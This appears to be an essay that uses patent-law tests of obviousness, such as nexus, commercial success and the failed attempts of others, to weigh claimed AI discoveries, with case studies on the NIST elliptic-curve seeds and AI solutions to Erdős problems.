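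Less than a month after applying for a patent in December 1941, Adams showed his battery to the US military. Army scientists watched demonstrations, ran their own tests and did not believe it was workable. In December 1942 George Vinal, a battery expert at the National Bureau of Standards, found Adams's data "far from convincing" and saw no reason to consider the device further. Eleven months later the Army decided that the battery worked and began ordering it from other companies without telling Adams, who found out in 1955.

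When Adams sued for payment, the government argued that his battery had been obvious. Inventors had long made batteries from zinc and silver chloride, it said, and the prior art showed that magnesium and cuprous chloride could replace them. The Court answered mainly on technical grounds. To combine these materials, a competent person would have had to ignore the accepted beliefs that a battery which heats up and keeps running when disconnected is impractical, and that water-activated batteries needed electrolytes harmful to magnesium. The government's examples included an 1880 patent by Skrivanoff. When an expert for Adams's side tried to build that battery, the result was a fire and then an explosion.

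The Court then considered how experts had reacted. They had not believed in the battery when Adams perfected it, but several later recognised its importance, and some even patented improvements. The experts' impressions were mistaken, but their recorded doubts became evidence of how surprising the result was.

The experts' doubts are unusually good evidence. Vinal wrote his assessment before he knew that the battery would succeed, so hindsight cannot have influenced it, and the doubters worked for the side that later called the battery obvious. But their doubts count in Adams's favour only because the battery worked. Experts also doubt devices that turn out to be useless, so a judge cannot infer anything about difficulty from scepticism until somebody has established that the result is correct.

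### Connecting an outcome to the thing claimed

Scoggin's sales did not help his case because they were not clearly due to what he had patented. Courts now call this connection between sales and the patented invention a nexus. Liu traces the explicit requirement for a nexus to a 1984 decision of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals. In *Fox Factory v. SRAM* (2019), the court described two ways to prove a nexus, and it applied both in *Volvo Penta of the Americas, LLC v. Brunswick Corporation* (2023).

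Volvo Penta patented a stern-mounted boat drive with propellers that face forward and pull the boat. This keeps the blades further from people surfing in the boat's wake. The company's Forward Drive went on sale in 2015 and was very successful. In August 2020 its competitor Brunswick launched a similar drive and, on the same day, asked the Patent Office to cancel Volvo Penta's patent. The office's appeal board agreed that the invention was obvious, because an engineer could have combined a 1989 stern drive with a 1952 outboard motor whose propellers could face forward.

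The easier way to prove a nexus is to get the court to presume it. The patent owner must show that the successful product contains the claimed features and is "coextensive" with them, which means roughly that it has no other important features. If the owner shows this, the challenger has to prove that something else explains the success. In *Fox Factory*, the product had significant features that the patent did not claim, so the court refused to presume a nexus. Volvo Penta also failed to show coextensiveness. Brunswick agreed that both drives contained the invention, but Volvo Penta only asserted that they were coextensive with it. Volvo Penta had also credited several patented features in its marketing, including exhaust-related ones that this patent did not cover.

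Without the presumption, a patent owner must show directly that the success resulted from the invention's distinctive characteristics. Volvo Penta had better evidence of this, much of it from Brunswick. Brunswick's internal documents called for a drive to match the Forward Drive and explained why facing forward made it valuable for wakesurfing. Boat builders had also been urging Brunswick to make such a drive. The court held that this evidence established a nexus between the success and the invention.

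Judges have not settled whether an invention's success must come from its new part. The Patent Office argued at the hearing that the features Volvo Penta relied on already existed in earlier drives. The court declined to consider the argument because the board had not used it, and added that a nexus can rest on the invention as a whole. Liu cites decisions that require a link to the novel elements when the invention is only one component of a product. That stricter rule is closer to the reasoning in the sprayer case. It is also safer for judging a discovery, because the question is what somebody added to existing knowledge. If chemists adopt an AI-designed catalyst mainly because the manufacturer sells it cheaply, their purchases are weak evidence of the design's merit.

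### How much should the evidence count?

The Federal Circuit accepted the nexus but found the board's weighing of the evidence too vague. The board had given "some weight" to copying, praise and commercial success, and "very little weight" to scepticism, the failure of others and long-felt need. Yet it had concluded that Brunswick did something close to copying, which courts usually treat as strong evidence, and had found nothing to offset it. It had also overlooked the almost fifty years that Brunswick had owned the 1952 patent without building the drive. The court reasoned that several pieces of evidence with modest weight should together count for more than any one of them, and sent the case back without deciding whether the patent was valid. However, copying and sales are not independent evidence, since a competitor copies a product partly because customers are buying it.

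The Federal Circuit has treated secondary considerations inconsistently for decades. In *Stratoflex* (1983), it said that they may be "the most probative and cogent evidence in the record" and that judges must consider them whenever a party presents them. In *Transocean v. Maersk* (2012), it acknowledged that it had rarely found them sufficient to overcome a strong initial case for obviousness, although it did find them sufficient in that case. Liu finds the same inconsistency in other decisions. In some, judges consider the evidence from the start, while in others they use it only to rebut a conclusion they have provisionally reached.

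The statements from *Stratoflex* and *Transocean* can both be true. Suppose the secondary considerations in a case are four times as likely to arise if the invention was non-obvious as if it was obvious. If the technical evidence is evenly balanced, they raise the probability of non-obviousness from 50% to 80% and decide the case. If the technical evidence has lowered that probability to 10%, the same facts raise it only to 31%. The Supreme Court similarly said in 1945 that such evidence matters only in a close case.

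Courts don't use numbers like these, and they can reach opposite conclusions about the strength of the same facts. *Nonobviousness* (Karshtedt, 2021) discusses Apple's patent on unlocking a phone by sliding an image across its screen. An earlier phone unlocked with a finger swipe but had no image to slide, and an earlier wall-mounted air conditioner had a slider on its touchscreen. Apple argued that its invention solved the old problem of accidental pocket calls, that Samsung had copied it, and that it helped sell iPhones. In 2016 a panel of Federal Circuit judges called this evidence weak. Later that year the full court called it "particularly strong" and upheld the patent. Anyone could check the sales figures, but judges had to decide what to infer from them about obviousness.

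Karshtedt would sort the evidence by time instead of dividing it into primary and secondary. Some evidence arises independently of the patent, generally before the application, and some arises in response to the invention or during its later development. The distinction is useful because the inventor's efforts cannot have produced the earlier kind. For example, Scoggin's advertising in 1957 cannot explain a record that engineers needed a better sprayer in 1950.

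### Sales, and counting victories

Liu writes that commercial success has traditionally been the most popular and most persuasive secondary consideration, but also a heavily criticised one. The legal scholar Robert Merges attacked it in 1988 because it is linked to technical difficulty only by a chain of inferences. A judge has to assume that the invention caused the sales, that other people saw the market beforehand, that they tried to serve it, and that they failed because the technical problem was hard. Merges preferred evidence that others had tried and failed, which bears directly on the last assumption.

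Volvo Penta said that it had not built its forward-facing stern drive ten years earlier because there was no strong market for one. A product that nobody developed for lack of customers can sell very well once customers appear, even if it was not hard to design. The Federal Circuit still counted the evidence in Volvo Penta's favour, since demand had existed for about a decade before the launch.

Liu has a more basic objection to judges using economic evidence. The legal test is what would have been obvious to a technical person, who has no special insight into sales or licensing deals. Liu agrees that economic evidence is informative, but thinks Congress or the courts should change the rules before judges use it. He would treat the failure of others and unexpected results as part of the main technical question.

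Court records cannot show how often each factor correctly indicates whether an invention was obvious. Darrow cites a count by Mandel in which only 41 of 93 court opinions on obviousness included any secondary considerations, but this measures how often parties offer such evidence, not whether it is reliable. Patents with plenty of this evidence still fail, such as a paving patent Darrow mentions, which the Supreme Court held invalid in 1969 despite evidence of commercial success, licensing, praise, copying, scepticism and long-felt need.

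Success rates in court are also misleading, because people choose which disputes to take to judgment. Lunney and Johnson imagine three patents with chances of 50%, 35% and 20% of surviving an obviousness challenge. The parties settle the first and third disputes and litigate the second, so litigated patents survive 35% of the time. The court then becomes more lenient, which raises each patent's chance by 15 percentage points. The parties now settle the first two disputes and litigate the third, whose chance has risen to 35%, so the observed rate stays the same despite a large change in the law. Announced AI discoveries are also a selected group when nobody publishes the number of attempts.

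Even a complete record of every patent dispute would lack the most important information, which is whether each ruling was correct. If a judge holds an invention obvious, no later experiment shows whether the judge was right. Patent law has therefore developed careful rules about which outcomes are relevant, but it has not measured how reliable any of those outcomes is as evidence.

### What carries over to research claims

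A court cannot leave a patent dispute open, so it needs a rule for cases of doubt. The challenger loses if it fails to prove that the invention was obvious. People judging a claimed AI discovery have no reason to give the developer the same benefit of the doubt, because they can say that the evidence is insufficient and wait.

The patent owner often chooses the evidence of success. Volvo Penta relied partly on an article in its own group's magazine, which the court recognised as marketing but still found informative. In a lawsuit, however, an opponent with money at stake looks for what the owner left out. Calmar produced the pouring-spout patent that the examiner had not cited, and the government put 24 earlier patents and treatises before the court in its dispute with Adams. The parties may also get to see each other's internal documents. An AI developer that announces a discovery usually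 faces no such opponent. Outcome evidence in an announcement has therefore been tested much less than the same evidence in a judgment, unless the developer pays outsiders to look for an earlier solution or a failed run.

The nexus requirement applies well to AI research, and so does the lesson of Scoggin's patent. His claims were narrowed during examination, but his evidence of need and success still described the whole sprayer. Some of the early claims about Claude Mythos Preview were narrowed in a similar way after it emerged that a person had specified the approach. In such cases, the importance of the problem is evidence about what the person and the system achieved together, and evaluators must work out separately what it implies about the system's contribution. Secondary considerations cannot settle this, because patent law deliberately ignores how an inventor reached the invention.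 They are also a poor guide to significance, because a result's difficulty does not determine its value.

The person of ordinary skill is harder to transfer, because AI is changing what ordinary practitioners can do. In *The Struggling Hypothetical*, Ni (2026) notes that the Federal Circuit endorsed a version of this person with access to machine-learning algorithms in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025). Ni thinks this makes the standard increasingly uncertain in drug discovery, where it is hard to say which model an average chemist would use or how well the chemist would tune it. Courts have long treated near-simultaneous invention by several people as a sign that a step was within ordinary skill. If several teams solve an old problem within weeks of getting the same new model, the problem may have been hard until then but routine for anyone with that model.

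## What do earlier failed attempts prove?

Failed attempts, which Robert Merges preferred to sales figures as evidence, also matter to AI developers, because a problem that has defeated specialists sounds harder than one nobody had looked at. The argument from those failures to the solver's ability goes like this:

1. Competent people tried to solve a problem.
2. It was the same problem that the solver later faced, and they had the same means.
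3. They failed.
4. So the problem is hard.
5. So the solver has an ability that they lacked.

With good records, anyone can check who tried to solve a problem, what they had to work with and whether they failed. Those failures are stronger evidence that the problem is hard if there were many attempts and they were independent. Using them to judge the eventual solver's ability means comparing the solver with everyone else who tried, which is unfair if the solver had many more tries.

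### How quickly failures add up

Suppose that every attempt on a problem has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding, that the attempts are independent, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bayes' theorem then gives *p* a probability density of (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n* after *n* failures, and the mean of that distribution is:

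**expected chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 ÷ (n + 2)**

The expected chance of success is 50% before anyone has tried, 10% after 8 failures and 2% after 48. The early failures matter most, since the first lowers the chance from 50% to 33% and the forty-eighth only from 2.04% to 2%. A specialist who is already pessimistic will also learn less from each failure.

Now suppose that an AI system solves the problem after 48 independent failures. If it is no better than the people who failed, its chance of succeeding on a single try was 2%. If it can solve such problems half the time, its chance was 50%. The likelihood ratio is 25, which is strong evidence that the system is better. But the ratio falls quickly if the system had more tries. A solver no better than the earlier ones has a chance of *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1) of succeeding at least once in *m* tries, which gives these figures for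 48 earlier failures:

| Tries by the solver | Chance of success if no better than earlier people | Chance if it succeeds half the time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 94% | 12 |
| 49 | 50% | almost 100% | 2 |
| 500 | 91% | almost 100% | 1.1 |

A developer that reports 48 failed attempts by other people but omits 499 of its own gives almost no evidence that its system is more capable than they are, though the result may still be a genuine contribution.

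### Few attempts, and attempts that nobody wrote down

A problem's age is a poor guide to how many people have tried to solve it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests AI systems on the unsolved mathematical problems in its *FrontierMath* collection. The mathematicians who contribute these problems estimate how many people have seriously tried to solve each one, and their estimates range from 2–4 to 50–100. If each of those people made one independent attempt, the formula gives the next attempt a 17–25% chance of success on the problems with the fewest attempts and a 1–2% chance on those with the most. All of these problems are "open", but there is much more evidence of difficulty for some than for others.

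The attempts may also be less independent than they look. The first problem AI solved in the collection was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that they could not prove it then or in several later attempts. People who return to their own problem usually bring many of the same ideas, so several failures by one pair are weaker evidence that a problem is hard than the same number by strangers. If the pair made five attempts, the next attempt would have a 14% chance of success if those five were fully independent, but a 33% chance if they amounted to only one.

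Missing records can distort estimates of a problem's difficulty in either direction. Researchers seldom publish failures, so a problem can be harder than its written history suggests. A missing success makes a problem look harder than it is, as with the Erdős question whose answer was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Failed attempts by people who hadn't found that paper would have been evidence of how hard the answer was to prove, but not that it was new.

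### The seeds behind American cryptography standards

A search that ended in October 2026 shows what can happen when earlier attempts share a mistake. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is an equation whose points can be combined in a way that is easy to carry out and very hard to reverse. Websites and software publishers use such curves for digital signatures. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a set of curves that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped to define. To get one number in each curve's equation, the NSA had put a "seed" through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the output.

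The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. Somebody who knew of a secret class of weak curves could have tried seeds until the hash function produced one of those curves, so some people suspected a backdoor. The best clue came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. In a passage quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), he says that the seeds came from a message "along the lines of 'Give Bob and Jerry a raise'", probably combined with a counter. Neither he nor Bob Reiter, who had written the code, remembered the details.

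Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for the origin of the seeds and repeated the story that they were hashes of English sentences. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, passed the story on to a wider audience. In *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty*, a group from the Ethereum cryptocurrency community then announced its own search for the input that hashed to a published seed. According to Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, some Anthropic employees had also tried and failed to find the phrase.

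In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model, Claude. Faridi (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee did not mention the phrase. The model had an answer in under 30 minutes. According to Owen's summary, Claude guessed that the original program had used one of the random number generators that came with C in the 1990s, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of one. When it cut the seeds into 32-bit blocks, some of them had a zero at the start of every block. This would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times, but a common generator called lrand48 produces this pattern because it outputs only 31 bits at a time.

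Such a generator multiplies its current state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Anyone who recovers the state can run these steps backwards. The seeds of the most widely used curves preserved fewer bits of each output, so Claude recovered the state with lattice reduction, a standard technique for this kind of problem. It then worked back to the starting values, which were clock readings taken between May 1997 and April 1998.

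Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer by writing his own version of the program. If it starts from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, it produces the published seed for P-256, one of the most important curves, as its 1,842nd candidate. There are 2^160 possible seeds and fewer than 2^39 ways to combine a second in 1997 or 1998 with a position among the first 7,000 or so candidates, so the chance that any combination would match a given seed by accident is below 1 in 2^121.

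The answer also makes a backdoor much less plausible. In 2017, two cryptographers described how the NSA might have used 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda calculates that the agency would have had barely 30 bits, or about a billion options, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates. Nobody knows why the program passed over about half of the seeds that would have worked. The Anthropic team donated the bounty to a non-profit, which tripled it to $36,864, as Robinson (2026) recounts in *A Good Day for Cryptography*.

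### Was the problem hard, or was the lead wrong?

Nobody, however able, could have found the phrase, because the seeds did not come from one. The people looking for it were trying to work out which sentence Solinas had used, a different problem from Claude's, which was to find where the numbers came from. The second premise of the argument from failure is therefore false in this case, and the failures are mainly evidence about Solinas's memory.

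Suppose searchers were 90% sure of the recollection. If it is wrong, every attempt fails. If it is right and every value of *p* is equally likely, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). After 8 failures the recollection is only 50% likely to be right, and after 48 it is 16% likely. Real searchers had some reason to persist longer. One wrong comma changes a hash completely, so they would have expected many failures even if the recollection was right. But at some point, repeated failures by people who share an assumption become stronger evidence that the assumption is wrong than that the problem is hard.

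The technical work behind Claude's solution seems to have been within reach of a good cryptographer who started from the right question. The seeds had been public for 25 years, anyone who split the numbers into blocks could have seen the zeros, and the remaining steps used known methods. Few specialists may have tried very hard, since Valsorda says that practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves even before the discovery.

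On the other hand, rejecting a first-hand account can be the hardest part of a problem, and apparently nobody who worked on this one managed it. The story had been on the public internet since 2023, so Claude may well have seen it in training and set it aside. It may also have benefited from an employee who didn't steer it towards the phrase. To help separate these explanations, somebody could give the same model the question together with Solinas's recollection, and give the question alone to cryptographers who hadn't heard the story. If the cryptographers also thought of ordinary random number generators within a day, the earlier failures were almost entirely due to the story.

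The result is correct and was new, but it is only modestly significant. Anthropic calls it "a fun closing chapter" and says nobody needs to do anything differently.

### When everybody gets the same tool

Earlier searchers may also have failed because they lacked something the solver had. In the sprayer case, the Supreme Court dismissed attempts made before the pouring-spout patent appeared, because those searchers did not have that patent to draw on. AI models raise the same issue on a larger scale, and patent scholars disagree about what this implies.

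Daniele Fabris, whose argument Ni sets out, thinks long-felt need can protect inventions made with AI, particularly drugs. Juries readily accept that patients needed a treatment. An inventor can also prove the need without explaining how a model reached its answer, which is often impossible. Evidence that competitors tried and failed would make the argument stronger. But American courts date a need from when somebody had identified the problem and people were trying to solve it, and in one case a three-year need was too short to overcome strong evidence of obviousness.

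Ni replies that AI weakens this defence in several ways. If a model makes an invention look obvious to begin with, the same evidence of need is less likely to outweigh that impression. Competitors with similar models will make progress at about the same time, so fewer needs will stay unmet for long. A judge may also ask what the people who failed would have achieved with the same AI assistance. Ni cites the patent scholar Mark Lemley, who argues that simultaneous invention can defeat a claim of long-felt need after an "exogenous shock" such as AI, when "everyone could easily achieve what they had long been unable to do".

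Ni and Lemley have the better argument about the size of the inventor's step, because a problem that was hard for decades can become routine for anyone with a new model. But a drug found that way is just as valuable to patients, so Fabris is right that a long-standing need still matters, because it is evidence that the result is significant.

Patent law compares an inventor with other people who have the same tools, but someone evaluating an AI system wants to know what the tool can do. If people fail to solve a problem for a long time without a model, and then almost everyone who uses the model solves it quickly, that is good evidence that the model made the difference. Suppose three teams each try an old problem once with the new model and all succeed. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected chance that a fourth team will succeed is now 80%, however many people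 failed without the model. Near-simultaneous discovery is therefore evidence that the model is capable, and it makes it less likely that a particular user was brilliant.

If several models succeed, no single one is special, but the whole generation is better than what came before. The conjecture from Brian and Larson may be an example. After the first AI solution, several other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved it in Epoch's general test set-up. Brian and Larson's earlier failures are therefore poor evidence that the first model had an ability its rivals lacked.

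Successes like these count as separate evidence only if the later solvers did not see the first solution. As of July 2026, Epoch's set-up lets models search the web, so a later model could find a published solution. Even solvers who haven't seen the solution may hear that somebody has succeeded, and so learn that the problem is solvable and worth their time. If people without the model also succeed in the same weeks, the cause may be a new theorem or dataset that had just become available to everybody.

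### Ordinary skill that includes machine learning

The Federal Circuit's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025) shows how a court can take account of a widely available tool. AliveCor had patented ways to detect an irregular heartbeat with a smartwatch. A light sensor tracks the wearer's pulse, and if something looks wrong, the wearer takes an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some of the patents' claims also required a machine-learning algorithm to detect the irregularity, without specifying what kind.

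Researchers used machine learning to classify heartbeats in 1997. In 2012 others used it to reduce false alarms in intensive care, combining up to 114 features from electrocardiograms, light sensors and other sources. The court agreed with the Patent Office's appeal board that applying machine learning to the watch's data would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Apple's expert knew heart monitoring but had no experience with complex algorithms. The court accepted his testimony because the claims covered machine learning only in general terms.

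The court refused credit for a routine use of a well-known technique. Ni points out that it did not assume the person of ordinary skill had the most advanced machine learning available, so the ruling is narrower than it may sound. To apply the same standard to a research claim, an evaluator would ask what a competent researcher could have done with the tools in common use at the time, and would discount failures by people who had worked without those tools.

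Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, considers what would happen if ordinary skill came to include generative AI, which might make every invention look obvious. He thinks patents would survive for sudden insights, which he associates with Nikola Tesla, but not for methodical experiments, which he associates with Thomas Edison, because AI can imitate only the methodical work. The curve seeds make this hard to believe, because Claude's decisive step was a guess that the numbers had a different origin from the one everyone else assumed. Perritt could reply that checking common random number generators is methodical work. But then the difference between insight and method depends on how somebody describes the work afterwards, when hindsight bias is strongest.

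*AliveCor* also shows that outcome evidence has to reach the person who makes the decision. In June 2022 a judge hearing a parallel dispute at the US International Trade Commission upheld several claims of the same patents. The judge found Apple's case for obviousness "strong" but thought AliveCor's secondary considerations outweighed it, especially the unusual amount of praise, some of it in a respected medical journal. The Patent Office's board never saw this evidence. Apple had refused to let AliveCor use the documents there, and AliveCor did not ask the board for help, so the Federal Circuit held that AliveCor had complained too late. The evidence might not have changed the result, since the board later found secondary considerations insufficient in two decisions on related patents.

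### What a useful record of failures would contain

A count of failed attempts means little without details of each one. A useful record of an attempt would give the date, the exact question, the tools and models used, the time spent, the earlier work the person had read, and the approach and its assumptions. Such records would have shown that all the phrase hunters relied on one man's memory. The reason for stopping matters too, because someone who ran out of money after a week has provided less evidence of difficulty than someone who proved that a whole class of methods cannot work. The solver should supply the same details for its own failures, including failures on other problems whose solutions it might have announced instead.

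Epoch AI collects part of this. According to its *About FrontierMath*, even a problem in the lowest of four tiers of importance must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. Based on two failures alone, the next attempt would have a 25% chance of success, so this minimum is a modest test of difficulty. Contributors also estimate how long the mathematician best suited to a problem would need for a 50% chance of solving it. These estimates are expert impressions, but contributors make them before anyone has a solution, so hindsight cannot affect them.

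Epoch AI runs each model it tests four times on every problem, with a limit of a million tokens (pieces of text) of output per run, so the number of attempts in its own tests is known. However, it stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its *FrontierMath* site on 27 June 2026, according to the site's change log. Epoch also doesn't see attempts made privately by others. For example, OpenAI has bought access to the programs that check solutions and can test its models' answers itself.

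Some of the recorded failures may also have causes other than difficulty. Epoch thinks it very likely that at least 10% of its problems have no solution that its programs could check, and hopes the figure is below 40%. A model that fails on one of those is in the same position as the people who looked for Solinas's phrase. In July 2026 Epoch removed two other problems because their checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, so a recorded failure on either could have been a correct solution that the program missed. Epoch already retires each problem once somebody solves it, and could then publish each failed run with its model, date and approach.

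## What does solving a listed open problem prove?

Detailed records of failed attempts are rare, so the evidence in an announcement is usually that the AI system solved a problem on somebody's list of open problems. AI developers have often taken problems from a database that Thomas Bloom put online in 2023, which collects the questions Paul Erdős posed in papers over several decades. By January 2026 it held 1,179 problems, 483 of them (41%) marked as solved.

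### What "open" means in Bloom's database

In Bloom's database, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one, according to a definition that Feng and colleagues quote. The label therefore does not imply that anyone has worked on the problem, although the word "open" suggests that mathematicians have tried to solve it and failed.

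Such searches are hard because a solution might not mention Erdős or use his wording. For example, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems listed as open. GPT-5 had located all ten solutions in the existing literature. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of the company, wrote on X about what GPT-5 had "found", in a post that is no longer online. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI faced a backlash after some of its researchers presented the results as mathematical breakthroughs.

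Locating them was still useful because it corrected ten entries in the database, but it was evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, not that it could prove new theorems. The episode also drew many more people to the database, and Terence Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems.

### What Google DeepMind found in 700 open problems

Two months later, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database still listed as open. Of the 212 answers that passed Aletheia's own checking step, twelve were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly reviewed the rest and picked 27 for experts to study more closely. The experts found that 13 of these addressed the question Erdős had meant.

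The run may also have produced good answers that nobody noticed. Feng and colleagues accepted a less accurate first round of grading in exchange for speed, and they had too few experts to read the answers to the 488 problems that Aletheia's checking step had rejected. They also had not told Aletheia which definitions Bloom's site uses, so when a technical term had two legitimate meanings, it often chose the wrong one. Some of the 50 answers that were correct but beside the point therefore reflect the team's setup as well as the model's ability.

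The team sorted the 13 useful answers into four categories.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known correct solution | 2 | 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Gave the first known correct answer to one part of a problem | 3 | 654 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution that people later found in the literature | 3 | 397 |
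| Literature identification | Pointed to a solution that somebody had already published | 5 | 333 |

**Problem 1051** concerns an increasing sequence of whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, in which the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. Aletheia proved that the infinite sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + … must be irrational. If the sum were a fraction with denominator *q*, then the part of the sum from the *n*th term onwards, multiplied by *q* × *a*₁ × … × *a*ₙ, would be a positive whole number. That part would therefore be at least 1 ÷ (*q* × *a*₁ × … × *a*ₙ). But the sequence grows so quickly that it is eventually smaller, which is a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call the problem "slightly non-trivial" and of mild wider interest. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and another Gemini system to generalise the result, and that work did become a research paper.

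**Problem 654** asks whether, among any *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, one point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting half the points on one axis, at powers of 2 and their negatives, and half on the other axis, at powers of 3 and their negatives. From any point, the points on the other axis come in pairs at equal distances, so no point has more than about three quarters of *n* different distances. The construction is so simple that Feng and colleagues wonder how carefully anyone had thought about the question. Erdős had written that his guess was perhaps too optimistic. Feng and colleagues count the solution as partial because earlier versions of the question also ruled out three points on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that case was wrong.

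**Problem 397** is about central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose half the people in an even-sized group. Erdős asked whether products of different coefficients are equal in only finitely many cases. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many. In the smallest case, the coefficients for groups of 6, 8 and 100 people have the same product as those for groups of 4, 12 and 98. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later found the same formula. After that, somebody noticed the match with a question in China's 2012 olympiad selection test. A commenter had called that question "too easy" on an olympiad forum.

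Erdős Problem 333 asks whether every sufficiently sparse set of whole numbers is contained in the pairwise sums of some very thin set. The answer is no, and it follows directly from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977, before Erdős posed the problem. When GPT-5.2 Pro answered the problem, people on social media briefly celebrated it as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. DeepMind's team, which had already found the 1977 paper using Aletheia, corrected them.

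### Why the count of new results kept falling

Feng and colleagues initially thought nine results were new and autonomous, but ended with five. They also counted substantially more answers to the intended question before ending with 13. Both counts fell because the team learned more about earlier work and the problems' wording, not because anyone found mistakes in the proofs. They describe their final classification as an upper limit on novelty, and find it highly plausible that people had discovered all the remaining AI solutions years ago but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

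A list of 700 open problems could be mostly accurate and still produce eight old solutions and only five new ones. Suppose that 35 of the problems (5%) have an overlooked solution in the literature, and that a model can solve a fifth of these but only 1% of the truly open ones. The model would then produce about seven old solutions and seven new ones. Before the run, each problem had a 95% chance of being truly open, but for a problem the model has solved, that chance is only about 50%. Solving a problem is evidence that it was wrongly listed as open, because problems with existing solutions are easier to solve.

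Solving problems on the same list becomes better evidence of novelty as models improve. If a stronger model solves half of the 35 problems with overlooked solutions and 10% of the others, it will produce about 17 old solutions and 66 new ones, so 79% of its successes will be new. DeepMind's proportion of old results describes its 2025 model on that list and may not apply to later models. Retellings can also hide which solutions were new. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a history of AI-assisted mathematics, Yang-Hui He (2026) records the run as 13 problems resolved, although people had already solved eight of them.

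Even a correct classification can leave doubt about where an answer came from. Feng and colleagues think "subconscious plagiarism" is very likely for problem 1089, which was answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Aletheia's reasoning log has no record of it opening that paper, but Aletheia repeatedly mentions a sequel with a nearly identical title and two of the same authors. The team still had to class the answer as an independent rediscovery, because its definition depended on the log. The result is old either way, but deriving an answer shows a different ability from recalling it. Developers could search their training data for the earlier paper, but outsiders usually cannot.

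Problem 75 combined several of these difficulties. It asks whether an infinite network with certain properties exists. Another internal DeepMind model answered a stronger version that Erdős had also asked, and the team later found essentially the same argument in a paper he had co-written in 1982. They could not tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it. Outside experts later found an error in the problem's wording. Erdős had omitted a condition on the network's size in a 1995 paper, and Bloom's site had copied his version. A formal proof would not have revealed any of this, since the proof was correct and the statement matched its printed source.

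### Problem 728 and the new results that survived

By late January 2026, Feng and colleagues counted eight Erdős problems that language models had fully resolved on their own, and three that the models had partly resolved. But the list includes problem 281, which the same paper elsewhere gives as an example of AI work that turned out to duplicate existing literature.

Problem 728, a question about factorials that GPT-5.2 Pro solved, is a better example of a result for which nobody reported an earlier solution. But Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the result and co-authored DeepMind's paper, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. It appears to draw on ideas of the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who did further work on the subject after the AI result. Barreto says the solutions to problems 401 and 729 also closely follow earlier human work. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to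 problem 205 resembles an informal argument that a user had posted in the discussion thread on Bloom's site.

Patent law's distinction between a new invention and a non-obvious one is helpful here. The answer to problem 728 was new, because nobody had given it before. Whether it was also non-obvious depends on how easily a specialist who knew Pomerance's papers could have reached it. Feng and colleagues believe the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions in their study. We can't tell from the database label whether such an expert had ever looked at the question. Epoch AI found AI solutions to Erdős problems hard to interpret partly because it was unclear how hard people had previously tried to solve them.

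By May 2026, an OpenAI model had refuted Erdős's well-known unit distance conjecture of 1946, so the objection that AI solved only obscure questions no longer held. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI announced ten more advances on 1 August, including solutions to three other Erdős problems.

### The release of 722 papers in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems from across mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not explain how the company chose these problems. It says the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*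 (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If so, human guidance during the work explains little of the success, though people still selected the problems.

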